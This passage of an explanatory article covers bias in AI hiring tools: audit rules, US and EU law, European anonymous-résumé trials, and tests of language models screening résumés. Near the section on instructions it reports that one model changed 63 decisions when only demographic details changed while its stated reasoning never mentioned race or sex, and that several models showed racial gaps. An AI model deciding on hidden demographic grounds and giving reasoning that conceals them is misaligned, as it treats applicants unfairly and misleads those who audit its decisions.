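Pooling affects these audits as well, because a vendor can combine records from several employers for a single audit. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge them all. An audit of pymetrics done this way could report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without revealing the 82 positions. The researchers recommend that auditors check each position separately.

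Compliance is also poor, partly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on "null compliance", where an applicant can't tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply.

### Federal policy has turned against adverse impact claims

The federal government has moved away from enforcing adverse impact, the legal theory Mobley's case depends on. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, supported him earlier in the case. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against adverse impact. That September, the commission moved to close workers' complaints that rested only on that theory.

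An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote adverse impact into Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley has. State laws such as California's also apply. But to prove adverse impact, an applicant has to show how a system treated everyone else, which an individual rarely knows. A federal agency can demand the employer's records of how applicants were treated, while a rejected applicant has to find a lawyer and go through years of motions to get them. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how the order would affect future policy.

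Disparate treatment remains a federal enforcement priority in principle, so white applicants could bring a claim against an employer whose language model slightly favours Black names.

### Recruitment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and its requirements apply without anyone having to prove discrimination first. The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for likely biases, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its operation and tell applicants that it is in use.

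The Act does not set a minimum impact ratio or require a name test. A developer could use impact ratios or a name test to show that it had looked for bias, and checking each position separately, as in the pymetrics study, would suit the duty to monitor.

These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, so employers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the earlier date. EU and national bans on discrimination already apply to employers that use software to reject applicants, regardless of the Act's timetable.

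## Does hiding the name, or correcting the model, remove the difference?

Hiding applicants' names tends to help minority applicants where employers had been discriminating against them, but it can hurt them where employers had been making allowances for them. This evidence comes from European trials in which employers received real applications without names or other personal details. Names are easy to delete before software screens an application, but other details can still reveal ethnicity. Telling a language model not to discriminate was unreliable in realistic tests, while editing the model's internal processing removed most of the gap between groups.

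### A French trial in which anonymity backfired

In 2006, France passed a law that required firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. The public employment service, Pôle Emploi, instead ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*.

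Pôle Emploi invited firms with more than 50 employees in eight French departments to take part, and 62 percent agreed. For each vacancy, an agent selected candidates who had the required skills. The firm then received, at random, either their full résumés or versions without the name, address, sex, nationality, photograph, age and family situation. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates for 598 vacancies. They counted immigrants, the children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates, so the group is broader than an ethnic one.

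Anonymity made things worse for these candidates. The gap in interview rates grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the gap in hiring grew by 3.7 points, according to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a press report on the early results, gives the odds behind the interview figures:

| | Full résumés | Anonymous résumés |
|---|---|---|
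| Minority candidates interviewed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates interviewed | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.80 | 0.27 |

J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France* reports that firms held about as many interviews as before but gave more of them to majority candidates.

This is partly because of which firms volunteered. With full résumés, participating firms were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as firms that had declined. Many of these firms seem to have wanted to hire from these groups, and anonymity stopped them.

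Behaghel and colleagues also found that the volunteers had been reading minority résumés more leniently, giving less weight to a period without work when they knew the candidate came from a disadvantaged group. An invented example shows how hiding names can then put minority applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose every applicant would score 70 without a career break. An employer deducts 10 points for a break, but only 4 if the applicant belongs to a minority, because he assumes discrimination made work harder to find. If 20 percent of majority applicants and 50 percent of minority applicants have had a break, both groups average 68. Without names, the employer deducts 10 points for every break, and the minority average falls to 65.

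IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of the European trials, also suggests that the résumés may never have been fully anonymous. Recruiters could have guessed a neighbourhood from the schools listed, or ethnicity from the languages. That might explain why a gap remained, but probably not why it became five times larger.

The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of this trial. But the trial cannot show what a compulsory rule would do, because such a rule would also cover the firms that declined to take part. In the American experiment by Kline and colleagues, the 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. If such companies stay out, voluntary schemes will miss much of the discrimination.

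### Sweden and the Netherlands

A trial in Gothenburg had the opposite result. Between October 2004 and June 2006, two of the city's districts had applicants for municipal jobs fill in a form that left out their name, sex and origin, and managers chose whom to interview from the form alone. *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2007) compared these districts with a third that recruited in the usual way, using data on 3,529 applicants for 109 jobs in all.

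They first estimated how much less likely applicants of non-Western origin were to get an interview than applicants of Swedish origin with similar qualifications for the same job. Then they compared that disadvantage under the two procedures:

effect of anonymity = disadvantage with ordinary applications − disadvantage with anonymous ones

With ordinary applications, non-Western applicants were 8.9 percentage points less likely than Swedish ones to get an interview, a gap equal to nearly half of the average applicant's chance. The gap was 0.4 points when applications were anonymous. Anonymity therefore raised non-Western applicants' chances by about 8 points relative to Swedish ones. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from less than half a point to about 16 points.

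The study found no matching improvement in job offers for non-Western applicants, who were 2.1 points less likely to get an offer in the ordinary procedure and 2.4 points less likely in the anonymous one. But only 167 people in the data received an offer, and the interval around the change runs from roughly −4 to +4 points, so anonymity could have closed the whole gap in offers without the study detecting it. The result therefore doesn't show that managers merely postponed their discrimination to the interview. Anonymity raised women's chances at both stages, by about 9 points for interviews and 7 for offers.

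The districts were not chosen at random, and the anonymous jobs attracted only half as many applicants each, perhaps because the extra form put people off. But the result is more convincing because the personnel office in the comparison district was itself working for ethnic diversity. It disliked the idea of anonymity, which it thought would hinder that work, and the French results seem to support this objection. Yet managers in that district interviewed non-Western applicants far less often than Swedish ones, so an employer's commitment to diversity is evidently a poor guide to how its managers read applications.

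Dutch results are closer to the Swedish ones. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* (Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, 2012) describes two trials in a Dutch city's administration in 2006 and 2007. The gap in interviews disappeared with anonymous applications, and the researchers found no gap in job offers with either anonymous or standard applications.

The Hague tried the idea a decade later. According to DutchNews' *The Hague city council to introduce anonymous job applications* (2016), the first trial covered 1,900 anonymous applications, and the chance of an interview rose from 5.6 to 9.3 percent for applicants of Moroccan, Turkish, Antillean or Surinamese background. That rise could mean only that the city was interviewing more people of every background. A longer study by Lieselotte Blommaert and Marcel Coenders, summarised in Radboud University's *More objective application procedures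 ensure greater equality in selection*, compared the groups directly, using more than 7,000 applications from 2015 to 2018. Before the change, applicants without a migration background were three times as likely to get an interview as applicants from those four groups, and twice as likely as all applicants with a migration background. Afterwards they were between 1 and 1.5 times as likely to get an interview, and the same was true of getting the job.

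The Hague also introduced standardised online forms during those years, and some of the improvement may have come from them. Every applicant answers the same questions, which leaves less room for a recruiter's impressions.

### Germany, and when hiding the name helps

In Germany, eight employers volunteered for a year-long trial that began in November 2010. They included four international companies and three public administrations. Krause and colleagues analysed each recruitment round separately, because the jobs ranged from apprenticeships to management posts and the number of applications per round ranged from 27 to 809.

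The effect of anonymous applications should depend on how the employer treated minority applicants before. Their chances of an interview should rise if the employer had been discriminating against them, stay the same if it had been treating everyone alike, and fall if it had been favouring them. According to IZA, the German results included cases of all three.

The trial was poorly suited to measuring the size of these effects. Most comparisons were with earlier recruitment or similar vacancies, not with randomly chosen applications. In the largest round, only 3 percent of the 809 applicants, about 24 people, had a migration background. With so few, chance could easily move their interview rate by 15 percentage points or more. The trial did show that blacking out details by hand was slow and led to mistakes, while a standard form without fields for them worked well. Some employers kept using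 anonymous applications after the trial ended.

| Trial | How researchers made the comparison | Minority interview chances with ordinary applications | With anonymous applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2009–2010 | Random assignment of vacancies | 2.4 points lower than others' | 13 points lower |
| Gothenburg, 2004–2006 | Other city district | 8.9 points lower | 0.4 points lower |
| The Hague, 2015–2018 | Before and after | Half those of others | Two thirds of others' to equal |
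| Germany, 2010–2011 | Mostly past or similar vacancies | Varied | Rose, fell or did not change |

The French trial has the best design, but it tested anonymity on unusually well-disposed employers. The other studies have weaker designs but more ordinary employers, at least in the two cities. Together, the results fit the simple rule that anonymity removes whatever effect the name had on the employer's decision. Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann found a similar pattern for sex in a randomised trial with new economics PhDs. Women were more likely than men to get an interview when recruiters saw the full application, but this advantage disappeared when applications were anonymous.

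Correspondence experiments find a penalty for ethnically distinctive names in most countries, so anonymous applications should help more often than they hurt. Before adopting them, an employer can check which is more likely in its own case by comparing interview rates for similarly qualified applicants from different ethnic groups.

Even where anonymous applications reduce discrimination, they do so only up to the callback. In the 12 experiments that followed testers through to job offers, the penalty after the callback was as large as the one before it. If hiding the name removed only the earlier penalty, minority applicants would still have 65 percent of a majority applicant's chance of an offer. The later penalty might also grow, because employers would now meet minority applicants they would have rejected on paper.

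### Applicants who hide their own ethnicity

Some applicants hide their ethnicity themselves, by using an English-sounding first name or leaving out an ethnic student society or a scholarship for minorities. Sonia Kang and colleagues studied the practice in *Whitened Résumés* (2016). They interviewed Black and Asian students in North America, about a third of whom had altered their own résumés. They then sent fictitious résumés to 1,600 American employers.

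About 25 percent of Black applicants got a callback when the résumé disguised both the name and the ethnic activities, compared with 10 percent when it disguised neither. For Asian applicants the figures were 21 and 11.5 percent. These differences are larger than those in most experiments that change only the name, which suggests that activities matter too. Employers might also have seen the undisguised activities as a sign of political commitment, so some of the penalty may not be for ethnicity itself.

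Employers whose advertisements said they valued diversity penalised the undisguised résumés about as much as other employers did. In a separate part of the study, students were less inclined to disguise their résumés when an advertisement contained such a statement. The statement may therefore lead applicants to reveal information that the employer then holds against them.

Disguise helps the applicant who uses it, but unlike official anonymity, it requires them to leave out real achievements, such as having led a society, while competitors still list theirs.

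### Deleting the name from a machine's input

Software can hide applicants' names perfectly, which German recruiters did badly with black ink. If the developer removes the name everywhere it appears, including in places such as the email address, it can't affect the screening system's score. This solves the problem if the name itself is the only cause of the difference in scores.

Hiding the name leaves in place every other detail that predicts ethnicity. In the earlier example of a program trained on biased callbacks, applicants' addresses alone reproduced more than a third of the gap. The pymetrics models did not use names, yet they had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of positions.

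Karvonen and Marks tested how language models respond to one such detail. They added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory), and both pairs were in the same two cities and of roughly similar standing. Several models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. College names also convey prestige and other things, so this doesn't prove that the models were responding to race, but deleting applicants' names would not have prevented the preference.

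An employer could also delete colleges, clubs, languages and addresses. Each deletion removes a proxy but may also remove something relevant to the job. The French result gives another reason for caution, because a program without information about an applicant's group has to treat a career break the same way for everybody, even if breaks are weaker evidence about the ability of people who faced discrimination. A program with that information could be trained to account for the difference, but using race in this way would itself be disparate treatment under US law.

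### Telling a model not to discriminate

The easiest way to correct a language model is to add a sentence to its instructions. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. These worked in simple tests, where the four openly available models they tested showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points.

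The researchers then added realistic details about the employer and kept the instructions against bias. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in the study's main results was 12 points, and it reached 15 with individual instructions.

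Meta's page included praise for diversity, which might have prompted the models to favour Black candidates and women. When Karvonen and Marks deleted that praise and reran the test, the gaps stayed about the same. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer therefore can't assume an instruction that worked in one prompt will work in another. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic details changed, and there was no mention of race or sex in its reasoning for any of those decisions.

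Other evidence on instructions is also mixed. When Keita and colleagues told models to act as a senior HR expert instead of an ordinary recruiter, the gap between men's and women's estimated salaries widened in some models and narrowed in others. They also cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants and another in which such instructions only hid bias.

Karvonen and Marks tested models that are no longer current, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Most of their prompts also lacked a full job description, which might give a model more to base its decision on than the applicant's identity.

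### Editing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and sex. When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that moving an activation along that direction makes the concept stronger or weaker.

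To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks gave each model short invented scenarios, some about people identified as Black and some about people identified as white. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u of length 1. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

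v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the race direction. The formula moves that position to the midpoint, b, and leaves everything at right angles to the race direction unchanged. If the white average is 3 and the Black average is −1, then b is 1. An activation at −0.5 moves up to 1, and one at 2.8 moves down to 1, so later layers receive the same value along this direction for both applicants. The researchers did the same for sex, in every layer and at every token.

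The edit worked much better than the instructions. In the same realistic tests, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also shrank the gap between applicants from Black and white colleges, although the researchers had built it from scenarios that didn't mention colleges. That is their best evidence that the models inferred race from the college, and it means the edit can counter some proxies that deleting names would miss.

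The cost depended on the model. Karvonen and Marks measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Score before the edit | Score after | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 3.7 |

In the simple tests, where there was little bias to remove, the edit changed the share of applicants that a model accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points. Both measures are reassuring but indirect, since neither shows whether the edited model still picks the most suitable people.

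A cruder version of the edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also mention an earlier edit by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but generalized poorly to differently worded prompts. So the method needs testing on each model and task.

The edit also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't have that access, which is why Karvonen and Marks could edit only the openly available models. Their directions separate Black from white and men from women, so a French employer worried about North African names would have to find a different direction. Although the edit makes a model treat similar applications alike, if one group has had fewer chances to gain the experience a job requires, its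 members will still get fewer interviews.

### Are algorithms easier to correct than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove and to fix. Mullainathan also ran the Boston and Chicago experiment with Bertrand.

Their argument starts from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who rejects a Black applicant can give a plausible reason, and may believe it. Nobody can rerun his decision with another name on the application. Someone who builds a screening program has to choose what it should predict, which information it may use and which past cases it should learn from. Investigators can examine each choice and check, for example, whether predicting managers' ratings instead of sales figures puts a group at a disadvantage. They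 can also run the program again with one detail changed. They don't need to understand its inner workings to do this, just as researchers running a correspondence experiment don't need to know what an employer was thinking.

Much of the evidence supports them. At an employer in The Hague where some groups had been a third as likely to get an interview, only 7 percent of managers believed that a migration background strongly affected an applicant's chances, compared with 37 percent of applicants. People who don't think there is a problem are unlikely to correct it. In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues used stored results from real applicants to calculate how hundreds of models would have scored them for jobs they had never applied for, whereas no researcher could put one applicant in front of hundreds of recruiters. Karvonen and Marks reduced an 11-point gap to almost nothing with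 a formula, and no training course for recruiters in these studies comes close to that.

Critics reply that investigators rarely get to inspect these systems. Bommasani and colleagues needed the vendor's agreement, which ran until the end of 2025 and came with confidentiality terms, and a judge has ruled that Workday can withhold its own bias tests from the people suing it. Kleinberg and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They say that the benefits will not come automatically and that the law would have to make firms keep records and open them to examination. They are therefore describing what algorithms could allow under such rules, and few hiring systems today fit that description.

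Data on applicants' race can also be missing. Employers using pymetrics decided whether it could ask applicants about their race, and about 60 percent of applicants had no race on file. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio without that information, so an employer that doesn't want to know the ratio can avoid it by not asking about race.

A test may also not match how the employer uses the system. This is true of name tests, as the effect of adding a careers page shows, and of tests on real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues counted anyone who scored above 0.5 as recommended, as the vendor did when it published results. Some clients instead sorted applicants into three or five tiers. If such a client interviews only the top tier, the impact ratio at 0.5 is a poor guide to who gets an interview, because a small difference in scores matters more at a higher cutoff.

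### Which kind of equality?

Even with full access and a perfect test, people would disagree about what to correct. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B could do it well. The employer can interview 100 people, and its system identifies the suitable applicants without error.

| Rule | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Impact ratio | Suitable people interviewed, A | Suitable people interviewed, B |
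|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview everyone who is suitable | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| Interview equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 83% | 100% |

Under the first rule, every suitable applicant gets an interview, but the impact ratio is below the American threshold of 0.8. Under the second, the ratio is 1, but ten unsuitable people from group B get interviews in place of ten suitable people from group A. No program could satisfy both rules, because group A has 60 suitable applicants and group B has 40.

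The choice depends partly on where those numbers come from. If "suitable" means that managers rated similar people well, and those managers were prejudiced, then 40 is too low and the first rule only looks fair. If group B had worse schools, 40 may be accurate, and the question is whether an employer should make up for the worse schooling. The French volunteers thought they should, at least a little, but they couldn't do so when applications were anonymous.

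US law limits what an employer may do about it. An impact ratio of 0.67 can lead to an adverse impact claim, but since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, which rules out the most direct way to raise the ratio. An employer can still look for another selection method that predicts performance equally well but excludes fewer people from group B. Software makes that search much easier, since a firm can test hundreds of versions of a model on past applicants before using any.
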